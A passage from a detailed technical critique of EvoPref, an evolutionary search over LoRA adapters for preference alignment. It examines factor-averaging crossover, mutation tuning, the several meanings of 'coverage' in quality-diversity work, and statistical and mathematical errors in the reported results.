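EvoPref draws γ at random between 0.3 and 0.7. Guo and colleagues chose to average the factors because the result always has rank 16 or less, while averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ can give a matrix of rank 32, which does not fit in a rank-16 adapter.

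Crossover can lose a change that both parents share, because different factors can encode the same change. If the matrices are single numbers, an adapter with B = 1 and A = 1 changes the weight by BA = 1, and so does an adapter with B = −1 and A = −1. Their even average has B = 0 and A = 0, so it changes nothing. At γ = 0.3 or 0.7, the child's factors have size 0.4 and change the weight by only 0.16. For any γ from 0.3 to 0.7, the child therefore loses at least 84% of the change its parents share.

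With full matrices there are many more ways for this to happen. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that any invertible r × r matrix G can be inserted between the factors without changing their product, because (BG⁻¹)(GA) = BA. Flipping both signs is the simplest case. EvoPref selects adapters by their answers, which depend only on the product, so selection does not directly push two lines of descent towards compatible factors.

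Multiplying out the blended factors shows what the child gets:

B′A′ = γ²B₁A₁ + (1 − γ)²B₂A₂ + γ(1 − γ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

With γ = 0.5, the child receives each parent's change at a quarter of its strength, whereas a true average would keep half. The rest of the child's change comes from cross terms, which combine one parent's B with the other parent's A, a pairing neither parent used. If the parents have the same factors, the cross terms supply exactly the missing half. If the factors are unrelated, the child has two weakened changes plus something close to noise. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives this expansion as a reason to average the products instead.

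The practical effect of the cross terms is less clear. *Mostly Reading* (2026) isolates it by scaling the factors so that each adapter's own change gets its proper weight, which corrects the loss of strength. For adapters trained on documents, merging with cross terms then did about as well as merging without them, but on a set of eight vision tasks, the cross terms lowered scores by about ten points. EvoPref doesn't rescale, so whatever the effect of the cross terms, its children would lose strength when the parents' factors are unrelated.

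The problem is less likely when the adapters share a starting point. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, trained adapters for the language model RoBERTa on several tasks. The trained A matrices were similar if they started out identical, even when the tasks differed, and dissimilar if they started from different random numbers, even when the task was the same. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) reports the same pattern for A in LLaMA2-7B. So adapters that start with the same A probably average fairly well.

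EvoPref's 32 initial adapters each start with different random weights. Guo and colleagues justify crossover partly by noting that all the adapters come from one base model, and they cite research that successfully averaged the weights of related models. But that research averaged complete weights. Sharing the base weights W₀ makes the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ comparable but does not align B₁ with B₂ or A₁ with A₂.

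Common ancestry within the search makes crossover less harmful. As selection goes on, more of the population will descend from a few successful founders, and close relatives have similar factors. Suppose the numbers in a founder's factors have a typical size of 0.01 and each mutation adds noise of the same size. Two lines that share 40 mutations and then mutate ten times each after splitting have a correlation of 41/51, or about 0.8. Without the 40 shared mutations, the correlation would be only 1/11. Crossover between recent relatives should therefore be fairly harmless, but crossover takes its partners from the archive, which is meant to keep old and unusual adapters, so they may be only distantly related.

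One fix is to rotate the adapters' factors into alignment before merging them, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do with preference-trained adapters in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. The rotation leaves each adapter's own change intact, and the merged adapter keeps the original rank. With three adapters trained for reasoning, this method improved Qwen3-8B by 6.8 points on average, more than the other merging methods they tried. Another fix, which they also tested, is to average the products and then cut the result back to the original rank. This would also address Guo and colleagues' worry about rank 32.

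A simpler fix would be to give every adapter the same random A, freeze it and evolve only B. Averaging B₁ and B₂ would then give exactly the average of the adapters B₁A and B₂A. Zhu and colleagues found that training B alone, with a random A, works nearly as well as training both. Freezing A would also cut the number of parameters EvoPref has to search from 6.8 million to 2.6 million.

Guo and colleagues report slightly better coverage with crossover than without it. That comparison doesn't show whether averaging the factors beats averaging the products. Even a crossover that weakens its parents might help a little by pulling extreme adapters back towards the base model.

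### How far 1,600 candidates can reach

The search starts with mutation noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01 and adjusts σ by the 1/5 success rule, a heuristic from the engineer Ingo Rechenberg. If more than a fifth of recent children improve on their parents, the steps are probably too small, and σ grows by a factor of 1.2. If fewer than a fifth do, σ shrinks by a factor of 1.2^(−1/4), or about 0.955. Four decreases cancel one increase, so σ settles where about one child in five improves on its parents.

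That needs many adjustments, but EvoPref makes only five per run, one every ten generations. Five increases would take σ from 0.01 to 0.025, and five decreases would take it to 0.008, so the rule can hardly correct a badly chosen starting value. Guo and colleagues also do not define "improve" for three scores. If it means dominance, and each score is equally likely to rise or fall independently of the others, a child succeeds only one time in eight. The rule would then shrink σ even though half of the individual score changes were improvements.

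The whole search evaluates 50 × 32 = 1,600 adapters, including the founders. A run takes 48 GPU-hours, so each adapter gets about 108 seconds of one GPU to answer 256 prompts and 100 questions and have the answers graded. The search evaluates one adapter for every 4,260 dimensions, far too few to try even a single change to each number in an adapter.

Very little of a random mutation goes in a useful direction. A random step with σ = 0.01 in 6.8 million dimensions has a length of 0.01 × √6,815,744, or about 26, but its component along any one direction is typically only 0.01. Even the best of 32 mutations moves only about 0.02 in the direction that would raise a score fastest, whereas a gradient gives that direction after a single batch.

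The search may still succeed, because most of the sideways movement may have little effect on the answers and there may be many useful directions. Evolution strategies have improved language models in larger spaces, as the study of school mathematics discussed earlier shows. However, they combine many random trials into one step, so the sideways parts partly cancel, whereas EvoPref keeps individual mutants with all their sideways noise. Starting from a model that already follows instructions probably helps a lot, because the search only has to shift existing behaviour rather than build it.

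### The thesis version

The thesis version keeps the population of 32, the rank of 16 and NSGA-II. Most of the rest is different:

| | Paper version | Thesis version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
| Generations | 50 | 200 |
| Objectives | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty | Reward, behavioural distance |
| Crossover | Averages factors with an archive member (30%) | Swaps half of the LoRA blocks between two parents (50%) |
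| Mutation | σ starts at 0.01 and adapts | σ stays at 0.01 |
| Survival | Not specified | Best 32 of parents and children |
| Grid | 1,000 cells of score combinations | 75 cells of behaviour |
| Result | About 187 archived adapters | 28 non-dominated adapters |

The biggest change is that the search now measures behaviour. A small language model, BERT, turns an adapter's responses into a list of numbers, and a standard statistical method reduces the list to three numbers. An adapter's second objective is its distance from the nearest other adapter in this three-dimensional space. Two adapters with equal rewards but different styles can now both earn credit if the three dimensions capture the difference. The 75-cell grid measures how widely the final adapters' behaviours are spread, but Guo does not use it for selection.

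The distance objective, though, favours any difference, wanted or not. Suppose one adapter starts giving strange answers and becomes the most isolated in the population. No other adapter can dominate it, however low its reward, because none matches its distance. It also has the highest value on an objective, so its crowding distance is infinite. NSGA-II will protect it until another adapter is at least as isolated and has at least as high a reward. An adapter's distance also depends on the rest of the population, so if a near-copy joins, the original's distance falls to almost zero even though the original has not changed.

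The new crossover is probably safer. A "block" likely means the B and A for one weight matrix. If so, each B stays with the A it evolved with, and the ±1 example cannot happen. The child may still combine layers that work badly together.

Guo's account has inconsistencies of its own. Guo writes in the text that all adapters start from random numbers, but in a diagram's caption that they start from DPO. This matters a great deal for the comparison with gradient methods, because if the adapters start from DPO, gradient training has already found a good model and evolution only spreads variants around it. The stated size is also puzzling. Guo gives 7.4 million numbers per adapter and says that the adapters correct all the attention matrices, but correcting all four kinds in 32 layers at rank 16 takes 13.6 million in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, whose attention matrices have the same shapes.

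Guo also suggests ways to use the 28 adapters after the search. A router could choose one from a profile of the user, a small classifier could choose one for each prompt, or the system could mix several adapters with different weights. Guo and colleagues mention choosing an adapter by context but do not describe a router. In both versions the search runs without a router, so it does not test whether users would get the adapter that suits them.

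## What "coverage" can mean

Coverage is always a share of some list, so a coverage figure means little until we know which list. Guo and colleagues report 82.5% coverage for EvoPref, counting the prompt clusters on which accuracy passes 60%. Guo's thesis reports 81.7% for its version, counting cells in a 75-cell grid of behaviours. The archive in the paper version also has cells, but only about 187 of 1,000, or 19%, are filled.

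### Four lists

| Coverage of | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Front points | Points on the Pareto front whose scores at least one adapter reaches | All points on the front |
| Cells | Cells that hold at least one adapter | All cells in the grid |
| Prompt clusters | Groups of similar prompts on which accuracy passes a threshold | All the groups |
| People | People who get an answer they accept | All the people the system serves |

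Coverage of clusters and people also depends on which adapter answers. Suppose one adapter is 90% accurate on half of the clusters and 10% accurate on the rest, and a second adapter has the opposite accuracies. If a cluster counts as covered at 60% accuracy, the pair covers every cluster when the best adapter for each cluster answers. If one adapter answers everything, it covers half of the clusters. If we average the two adapters' accuracies, every cluster scores 50% and none is covered.

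Measuring coverage of people requires a router, or at least an assumption about one. The resulting figure also does not show who is left out. At 80% coverage, the remaining 20% could all belong to one group.

A population can do very well on one list and badly on the next. Take a front with five points, the nine-cell grid of length and tone from earlier, ten prompt clusters and 100 people:

| Population | High | Low |
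|---|---|---|
| Five adapters with the five best trade-offs, all long and blunt | 5 of 5 front points | 1 of 9 cells |
| Nine adapters, one per cell, all accurate on the same two topics only | 9 of 9 cells | 2 of 10 clusters |
| Two adapters that match a panel's labels on every topic by writing long answers, when 80 people accept only short ones | 10 of 10 clusters | At most 20 of 100 people |

The last case arises because clusters sort prompts, not people. Accuracy within a cluster also depends on whose labels define a right answer.

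### Trade-offs within each cell

The gap between front points and cells occurs in real searches. *Multi-Objective Quality Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Richard and colleagues, 2022) introduced multi-objective MAP-Elites (MOME), which keeps a whole Pareto front in each cell. When a new solution arrives in a cell, MOME discards it if any occupant dominates it. Otherwise, MOME adds the new solution and removes any occupants that the new solution dominates.

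In the earlier example, MAP-Elites lost adapter C, the most harmless one, because it shared a cell with B. MOME would keep both, because neither dominates the other. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) uses the same rule to keep both in the same cell when one molecule has better optical properties and another has a better energy score.

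Pierrot and colleagues compared MOME with NSGA-II on simulated robots that had to run fast while using little energy. The descriptors measured how often each foot touched the ground, so each of the grid's 128 cells represented a style of running. Each method had 20 runs per robot, with a million evaluations per run.

They compared fronts by hypervolume because the true front is unknown, so nobody can count its points. With two objectives, hypervolume is the area of score combinations that at least one solution dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. For adapters A (0.9, 0.3), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0.4, 0.9), measured from (0, 0), it is 0.63. B alone has a hypervolume of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is 78% of the total, although it is only one of the three points on the front. Hypervolume is therefore not the same as coverage of the front either.

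On all three robots, the hypervolumes of the overall fronts showed no statistically significant difference between the methods. But NSGA-II improved only a few styles of running, while MOME improved solutions across the grid. MOME had the highest sum of the cells' hypervolumes in every experiment. So a search designed to cover the front can match MOME on that front and still cover far fewer kinds of behaviour.

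Hypervolume also didn't reflect a difference between the fronts. On one robot, MOME found slow, energy-saving runners that NSGA-II missed. Pierrot and colleagues point out that speed accounted for most of the hypervolume on another robot, because speed ranged up to 4,000 while energy use varied by only about 4. A search could therefore score well on that robot mainly by finding fast runners.

Pierrot and colleagues allowed up to 50 solutions per cell and replaced solutions at random once a cell was full. The later paper *Improving the Data Efficiency of Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (Janmohamed, Pierrot and Cully, 2023) instead removes the solution with the smallest crowding distance. The share of cells filled would not reflect either change, because it counts a cell with 50 solutions the same as a cell with one.

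### Adapters and their answers

A grid can sort either adapters or individual answers. Sorting adapters gives each one a single position, typically the average over its answers, so it occupies one cell. A single adapter can reach many cells if the grid sorts its answers individually.

Suppose an adapter gives short, blunt answers half the time and long, warm ones the other half. If we place each adapter by its average behaviour, this one covers the cell for medium length and neutral tone, although it never gives an answer like that. Its individual answers cover two other cells.

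If nine adapters each occupy a different cell and behave consistently, a router can give a user short, blunt answers every time, whereas one adapter whose answers are scattered over the nine cells gives them only occasionally. Some of the scatter may also come from the prompts, since a good answer about tax law is longer than one about the capital of France. To measure a real choice of styles, we would have to compare answers to the same prompt.

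The thesis version reports that 28 adapters cover 81.7% of a 75-cell grid. With one cell per adapter, they could cover at most 28/75, or 37%, so the figure must be measured another way. It may include every cell that the adapters' answers reach, or every cell filled by any adapter the search tried, which would be about 6,400 adapters over 200 generations. Pierrot and colleagues use the second method for NSGA-II and warn that its final population alone would give a sparser map. If the figure includes every adapter tried, it describes which cells the search reached, and a developer could not deploy most of those adapters.

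### What deserves a cell

Someone has to decide which measurements are objectives and which are descriptors. Zhao and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, give an example from a cooperative cooking game. They want kitchen maps that are difficult and mostly empty, so difficulty and emptiness are objectives. They also want some maps that lead the two players to share the work evenly and others that lead them to specialise, with no preference between the two, so the division of work is a descriptor.

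The paper version of EvoPref doesn't fit this distinction. Its cells are combinations of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so a full archive would include an adapter that scores 0.1 on all three, which nobody wants. With descriptors like length and tone, an empty cell may mean that some users can't get the kind of response they want, but in EvoPref's archive many cells are better left empty. Filling 19% of the cells is therefore neither good nor bad in itself.

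### Asking a language model

Descriptors such as the tone of a text are hard to program, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF; Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to compute them. To place an opinion piece in the archive, QDAIF prompts the model to say whether the piece is positive or negative and uses the probabilities of the two answers as the descriptor. A separate prompt produces the quality score. The method is otherwise close to MAP-Elites, except that a language model also writes the new candidates, using existing texts as examples. The archive holds texts rather than models, so its coverage measures the range of answers it contains.

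In the main experiment, the system wrote opinions about plant-based food and short stories about a spy and a politician. The stories varied in genre (romance to horror), in ending (happy to tragic) or in both. Bradley and colleagues repeated each 2,000-iteration run with five random seeds. They compared methods by QD score, the sum of the best quality in each cell, which increases when a method fills more cells or finds better texts for them. QDAIF scored significantly higher than all four baselines.

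Human raters saw a smaller difference:

| Method | Human QD score | Human quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Same example texts every time | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Same examples, shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 |

The strongest baseline involves no search. It samples repeatedly from one prompt with a few handwritten examples, which Bradley and colleagues chose to span the range of behaviours. The raters, who were some of the authors and their colleagues, did not know which method had produced which text. They agreed with the model about where QDAIF's texts belonged 83% of the time, so the descriptors seem reasonable. But by their ratings, the search added almost nothing to a good set of examples.

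A second experiment used GPT-4 to write poems in five genres and five tones, with quality ratings up to 10, so the highest possible QD score was 250. After 200 iterations, QDAIF scored 130, rewriting one seed poem repeatedly scored 99, and asking for 200 poems without further guidance scored 76. QDAIF still left some cells empty, including some for limericks. When Bradley and colleagues named a random genre and tone in each rewriting prompt, QDAIF did about as well as asking GPT-4 for a new poem in a random genre and tone. If developers can describe a cell in words and the model can follow the description, they may not need evolution to fill it. This probably applies to cells for short, blunt answers too.

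The coverage of a given set of texts also depends on where the edges of the cells are set. Bradley and colleagues found that equal steps in the model's score did not match equal changes in the text, so they made the cells narrower near the extremes.

### Asking people what looks alike

People can often tell that two things are similar without being able to name the descriptor. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn descriptors from such judgements. A judge sees three solutions and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the judge picks the second, training adjusts the positions z₁, z₂ and z₃ to reduce this loss:

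max(0, m + distance(z₁, z₂) − distance(z₁, z₃))

The loss is zero when the third solution is farther from the first than the second is by at least the margin m. The positions then serve as descriptors for MAP-Elites. As the search finds new kinds of solution, the method collects more judgements and updates the positions.

Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, where the true descriptor is the position of the arm's tip. They computed the "human" judgements from that position. After each search, they sorted the solutions into a separate grid based on the true descriptor:

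| Descriptor that guided the search | Cells reached at any time | Cells in the final archive |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without judgements (four variants) | 54–63% | 19–20% |
| Learned once from judgements | 63% | 34% |
| Learned from judgements and updated | 77% | 60% |
| True position | 80% | 80% |

The descriptors learned without judgements come from standard statistical methods that find the largest variations in the data. Searches using these descriptors reached more than half of the true cells, but their final archives kept only about a fifth. They discarded differences that mattered because the descriptors did not capture them. The thesis version of EvoPref derives its three behavioural dimensions similarly, by compressing a language model's output without asking anyone which differences matter. Its 81.7% could therefore hide a similar loss, although a robot arm is very different from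 a chatbot.

Learned similarity is also only a partial solution. In a harder test, with a robot navigating a maze, the final archive covered 27% of the true cells, compared with 53% with the true descriptor and 21–24% without judgements. Both tests also used a single, consistent judge. People may disagree about which of two answers is more like a third, and pooling their judgements could then lose minority distinctions, just as a pooled reward loses minority preferences.

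The best evidence that people value the result comes from image generation, where a model trained on human data supplied the similarity judgements. Fifty raters compared the more varied set of images with the highest-scoring ordinary samples from the same generator. They preferred the varied set 58% of the time and the ordinary samples 32%. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) takes a similar approach on robot-control tasks and also gets solutions that are more diverse by the human standard.

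### Letting skills take turns

A third approach uses task scores as descriptors, as EvoPref does, but changes their roles during the search. *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) combines the skills of writing code, operating a computer system and querying a database. CycleQD keeps one archive per skill. In the coding archive, a candidate's scores on the other two skills determine its cell, and the candidate with the highest coding score keeps the cell. CycleQD draws parents from each archive in turn, and each child can enter all three. Because candidates for a cell are compared on a single score, CycleQD avoids the stalemates that can block improvements in EvoPref's cells.

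The search starts from three copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each fine-tuned with gradients on one skill. Crossover mixes two parents' weight changes. Mutation rescales the main components of the result instead of adding random noise to every weight. Kuroki and colleagues divided each descriptor into 15 bins, giving 225 cells per archive, and ran 1,200 generations, 400 for each skill. They then merged the best model from each archive into one.

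| Model | Coding | Database | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-skill expert on each task | 70.4 | 42.4 | 30.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Experts merged with NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

CycleQD beat fine-tuning on all the data by 5.4 points but NSGA-II by only 0.8, and NSGA-II did better on databases. Rotating the roles did help, raising the average without mutation from 47.6 to 49.4. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights, as EvoPref does, lowered the 49.4 to 48.5, while the mutation that rescales components raised it to 51.7.

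Every reported score belongs to one merged model, so these results provide little evidence about coverage. The archives help the search find good parts, but the final merge removes most of their variety. This is a legitimate use of quality-diversity search, but it is not evidence that a varied population serves a wide range of users.

A practical difficulty with grids is choosing their limits. In CycleQD, Kuroki and colleagues set the range of each skill from 85% of the weakest expert's score to 115% of the strongest expert's. Janmohamed and Cully (2025) warn in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* that if such a guess is wrong, the grid can waste cells on impossible behaviours or fail to separate real ones. Their method avoids the guess because it uses no grid and compares each solution with its neighbours instead. But without a fixed list of cells, measuring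 the percentage filled requires a separate grid.

### A bound on the size of the map

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents QD-LLM, a system that evolves soft prompts and has an apparent mathematical guarantee of coverage. A soft prompt is a short block of numbers (about 32,000 here) that goes in front of the ordinary prompt and steers a frozen language model. Each cell stores one text and the soft prompt that produced it. The descriptors combine semantic features, which summarise a text's meaning, with explicit features such as a program's length.

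On HumanEval, QD-LLM filled 41% of the archive's 1,024 cells and QDAIF filled 28%. With a budget of 500 evaluations, no method could have filled much more than 49%. The quality of the programs in those cells is harder to judge. A program scores 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and QD-LLM's scores sum to 26.3. That would mean about 26 of its roughly 420 filled cells hold a working program, but Guo and colleagues may have rescaled the sum.

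The guarantee is about something else. It uses the covering number N(ε), the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together cover a space. This is roughly a count of the behaviours that are far enough apart to tell apart. The theorem says:

N_hybrid(ε) ≥ N_semantic(ε/√2) × N_explicit(ε/√2) / e^I

I is the mutual information between the two kinds of descriptor, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The formula has no term for the search. The bound concerns the size of the map, not how much of it the search fills, so it would be the same if QD-LLM returned a single program.

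Enlarging the grid can lower coverage. Suppose nine adapters fill a nine-cell grid of length and tone. If we add a third descriptor with three bands, the grid has 27 cells, and the same nine adapters fill only a third of them.

The theorem is also false as stated. It rests on a lemma that the covering number of a combined space equals the product of the two separate numbers at radius ε/√2. In fact, the product is only an upper limit. Take two independent descriptors that each run from 0 to 1, so that together they form a square, and let ε = 0.56:

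- The radius for each line is 0.56/√2 ≈ 0.396. One interval of that radius covers a length of 0.79, so each line needs two, and the lemma gives 2 × 2 = 4.
- Cut the square into two halves, each 0.5 by 1. A disc around the centre of a half has to reach its corners, at a distance of √(0.25² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.559. Two discs of radius 0.56 therefore cover the whole square.

The descriptors are independent, so I is zero and e^I is 1. The theorem then gives a lower bound of four balls, but two are enough. The error in the proof is in the step that projects a ball of radius ε onto each descriptor, where the projection is given a radius of ε/√2 instead of ε.

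Replacing ε/√2 with 2ε gives a true lower bound, but a much weaker one. With the five descriptor dimensions that QD-LLM uses for stories, the guaranteed number is about 180 times smaller at small radii.

Guo and colleagues make a separate mistake when they estimate e^I, where I is mutual information in nats (units based on natural logarithms). They measure normalised mutual information, which is I divided by the smaller of the two descriptors' entropies, and get 0.07 to 0.11. They then put e^I at about 1.08 to 1.12, which is roughly what comes from using the normalised values as I. To recover I, they would have to multiply by that entropy. If it were 5 nats, as for about 150 equally likely values, a normalised value of 0.08 would mean I = 0.4 and e^I ≈ 1.5. The bound would then shrink by a third rather than by less than a tenth.

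QD-LLM's measured coverage does not depend on the theorem, so the 41% stands or falls with the experiment.

### Differences nobody measured

Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that QDAIF explores only the descriptors that somebody specifies. A search over romance and horror, for example, is not designed to find both first-person and third-person stories. The choice of descriptor can also distort the results. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model to propose more descriptors, but the search would still cover only the descriptors on that longer list.

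The college-admissions chatbot from earlier learned in training to leave out the Pell Grant. Its developers could evolve nine adapters that fill every cell for length and tone, giving 100% coverage, and all nine might still leave out the grant. A mutation might produce an adapter that mentions it, but mentioning it would not keep that adapter from being replaced by a higher-scoring one in the same cell. If the developers made mentioning the grant a descriptor, the grid would have 18 cells, and nine of them would be open only to adapters that mention it. But the developers would first have to know that the grant matters to some of their users.

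## What the EvoPref experiments measured and found

The main result in the paper version is that EvoPref covered the most prompt clusters. It covered 82.5% of the 50, or about 41, while ORPO covered 70.0%, or 35. Guo and colleagues chose the 60% accuracy threshold for coverage because, at their cluster sizes, it is distinguishable from guessing. They do not define accuracy on a cluster, but it is probably the share of preference pairs in which the model favours the answer the labeller preferred, so guessing would score 50%.

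### Thirty runs per method

Every method started from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, trained adapters of the same shape and had 48 GPU-hours per run. Guo and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds and report medians.

The gradient methods were DPO, ORPO, IPO and KTO, which each produce one model per run. CMA-ES and random search also end with one adapter, the best by a weighted sum of the three objectives. MOEA/D spreads 32 adapters over 32 weightings of the objectives. SMS-EMOA also keeps 32 adapters, favouring those that add most to the hypervolume.

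| Method | Adapters at the end | Clusters covered | Collapse rate | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 67.1% | 23.3% | 74.9% |
| Random search | 1 | 68.8% | – | 71.3% |
| ORPO | 1 | 70.0% | 20.6% | 75.0% |
| CMA-ES | 1 | 72.5% | 18.1% | 74.0% |
| MOEA/D | 32 | 76.9% | 15.5% | 74.5% |
| SMS-EMOA | 32 | 78.2% | 14.1% | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | about 187 | 82.5% | 11.0% | 75.5% |

The coverage gap between EvoPref and ORPO is too large to be explained by chance differences between random seeds. The middle half of EvoPref's runs covered 80.8% to 84.1% of the clusters, while the middle half of ORPO's covered 68.4% to 72.1%.

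The collapse rate is the share of prompts on which responses follow nearly the same template (over 90% similarity). It measures repeated wording, not preference collapse, since a model could phrase its answers in many ways and still express the majority's preference every time.

The archive does seem to offer a real choice. Some adapters score above 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness, while others score above 0.95 on harmlessness and 0.72 on helpfulness. Across the archive, the two scores have a correlation of −0.67. (Selection probably causes some of this, because it favours adapters that are strong on at least one objective.)

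Guo and colleagues also ran tests on 500 real user queries from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that they did not use in the search. EvoPref covered 79.8% of clusters and ORPO 67.1%, so the gap remained. The researchers do not explain what counted as a right answer to these queries. If they used 50 clusters again, each would have only about ten queries, and guessing would get more than 60% right on about 17% of the clusters.

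### A small gain in quality

EvoPref beats ORPO on RewardBench by half a percentage point, and the middle halves of their runs mostly overlap (74.6–76.3% for EvoPref and 74.1–76.0% for ORPO). Guo and colleagues report that this lead is statistically significant after Holm's correction, which guards against chance results when a study makes many comparisons. With seven comparisons, Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six, and so on. The p-value against ORPO, 0.018, is the fifth smallest, so it is multiplied by three and becomes 0.054, not the 0.036 that Guo and colleagues give. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the lead over ORPO is not significant. Holm's method then counts all larger p-values as non-significant, so the leads over MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA are not significant either.

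RewardBench also measures quality only indirectly, because it tests whether a model can pick the better of two given answers rather than whether its own answers are good. It is limited even as a test of judging. In *RMGAP* (2026), which uses more diverse preferences, a DPO-trained Llama model picked correctly only 55% of the time. A DPO-trained model judges an answer by how much more probability it gives the answer than the reference model does. *RewardBench* (2024) reports that performance fell to about chance when the evaluation used the wrong reference model. Guo and colleagues do not say how they scored their adapters, or whether 75.5% is the result for one adapter, an average or the whole archive.

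The results don't include the untuned starting model, so we can't tell how much any method improved it. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations out of ten, EvoPref scores 7.62, ORPO 7.58 and DPO 7.51. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) reports 7.6 for the starting model, but *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) reports 6.6 for the same model, so scores are only loosely comparable across studies. Still, 48 GPU-hours of tuning may have added almost nothing on this test.

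The TruthfulQA scores, 53.3% for EvoPref and 51.5% for ORPO, are harder still to interpret because Guo and colleagues do not name the measure they used. In *TruthFlow* (2025), the starting model scores from 47% to 75%, depending on the measure. EvoPref's 53.3% is an improvement on the starting model if Guo and colleagues used the measure that gives 47%, but a decline if they used any of the other truthfulness measures in *TruthFlow*.

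The starting model may already have been trained with DPO, which Mistral AI lists among the alignment techniques behind its instructed models. If so, the experiment compares two ways of further tuning a model that has already had gradient-based preference training, and EvoPref's result depends partly on gradients.

Some of the tests also overlap with the search. Llama Guard 3 graded harmlessness during the search and again in the final safety test, where it rated EvoPref's answers safe on 91.2% of 500 adversarial prompts and ORPO's on 89.7%. An adapter that had learned to exploit the classifier's errors would do well on both. The full TruthfulQA test has 817 questions, including the 100 that the search used for its honesty score. EvoPref's lead of 1.8 points over ORPO is about 15 questions, and the whole lead could come from those 100. Reporting results on the other 717 separately would have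 shown whether it did.

HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, gives better evidence on safety. The archive's safest adapter gave safe answers to 91.2% of them, compared with 86.4% for ORPO. But Guo and colleagues picked that adapter for its harmlessness from an archive of well over a hundred, whereas ORPO produced only one model. The result shows that choosing from an archive can help a developer who wants safety, but it does not show that evolution is the best way to fill the archive.

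### What the ablations support

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and run it again. Guo and colleagues did this 30 times for each part:

| Version of EvoPref | Clusters covered | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| Population of 64 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| No crossover | 79.0% | 74.7% |
| Population of 8 | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| No archive | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| No crowding distance | 70.0% | 74.0% |

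Removing crowding distance is the cleaner of the two main tests because it leaves the archive in place. Without crowding distance, coverage falls to ORPO's level, below that of CMA-ES, which optimises a single objective. So a population with three objectives and an archive isn't enough for high coverage in this system. Selection also has to reward spread, as Mouret and Clune's observation about ordinary evolutionary algorithms would suggest.

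Removing the archive takes away the memory of earlier adapters and the source of crossover partners, and cuts the final set from about 187 adapters to at most 32. Any of these changes could lower coverage. Without the archive, EvoPref also does worse than MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA, which have the same population size of 32. EvoPref's NSGA-II selection may therefore be the weakest of the three selection methods here, with the archive compensating for it. Giving SMS-EMOA the same archive would help test this, but Guo and colleagues do not report that experiment.

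Random search covers more clusters than DPO. It tries adapters with random weights and keeps the best, so the result may behave much like the starting model. If so, the starting model could already cover nearly 70% of the clusters, and gradient training may have added little coverage or even reduced it. That would be consistent with either preference collapse or a measure that barely responds to preference training. The missing row for the starting model would also help check this.

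Guo and colleagues also varied four of EvoPref's settings. Coverage stayed between 74.3% and 82.5%, so the result does not depend on one particular choice. The default, which they had chosen on validation data, was the best value for every setting. They describe no comparable tuning for the gradient methods, which all used the same learning rate, and they concede that well-tuned gradient training may produce a competitive single model faster.

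### One model against many

In the first table, coverage rises with the number of adapters each method returns. Methods with one adapter cover 67% to 73% of clusters, those with 32 cover 77% to 78%, and EvoPref, with about 187, covers 82.5%. Guo and colleagues do not explain how they computed coverage for an archive. If a cluster counts as covered when any adapter passes the threshold, a larger set has an advantage even without evolution.

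If two ORPO models each cover 70% of the clusters and miss the same ones, the pair still covers 70%. If their misses are independent, the pair covers 1 − 0.3² = 91%, which is more than EvoPref covers.

Chance could also contribute to coverage. A cluster needs about 70 preference pairs for a score of 60% to be distinguishable from guessing. An adapter that guesses at random on every pair would pass the threshold on about 4% of clusters that size. With 187 such adapters guessing independently, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one passes on a given cluster, so an archive of them would have almost perfect coverage. Real adapters share a base model and tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect would be much smaller.

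There is some evidence against the any-adapter reading. The version without crowding distance still has an archive but covers no more clusters than a single ORPO model does. Finer grids can hold more adapters, yet coverage falls from 82.5% with 1,000 cells to 81.4% with 8,000. Guo and colleagues may instead have averaged coverage over the archive, which would make the comparison with ORPO fairer. But if the average adapter covers 82.5% of clusters, EvoPref has found better individual adapters, and the result is little evidence that keeping many of them helps.

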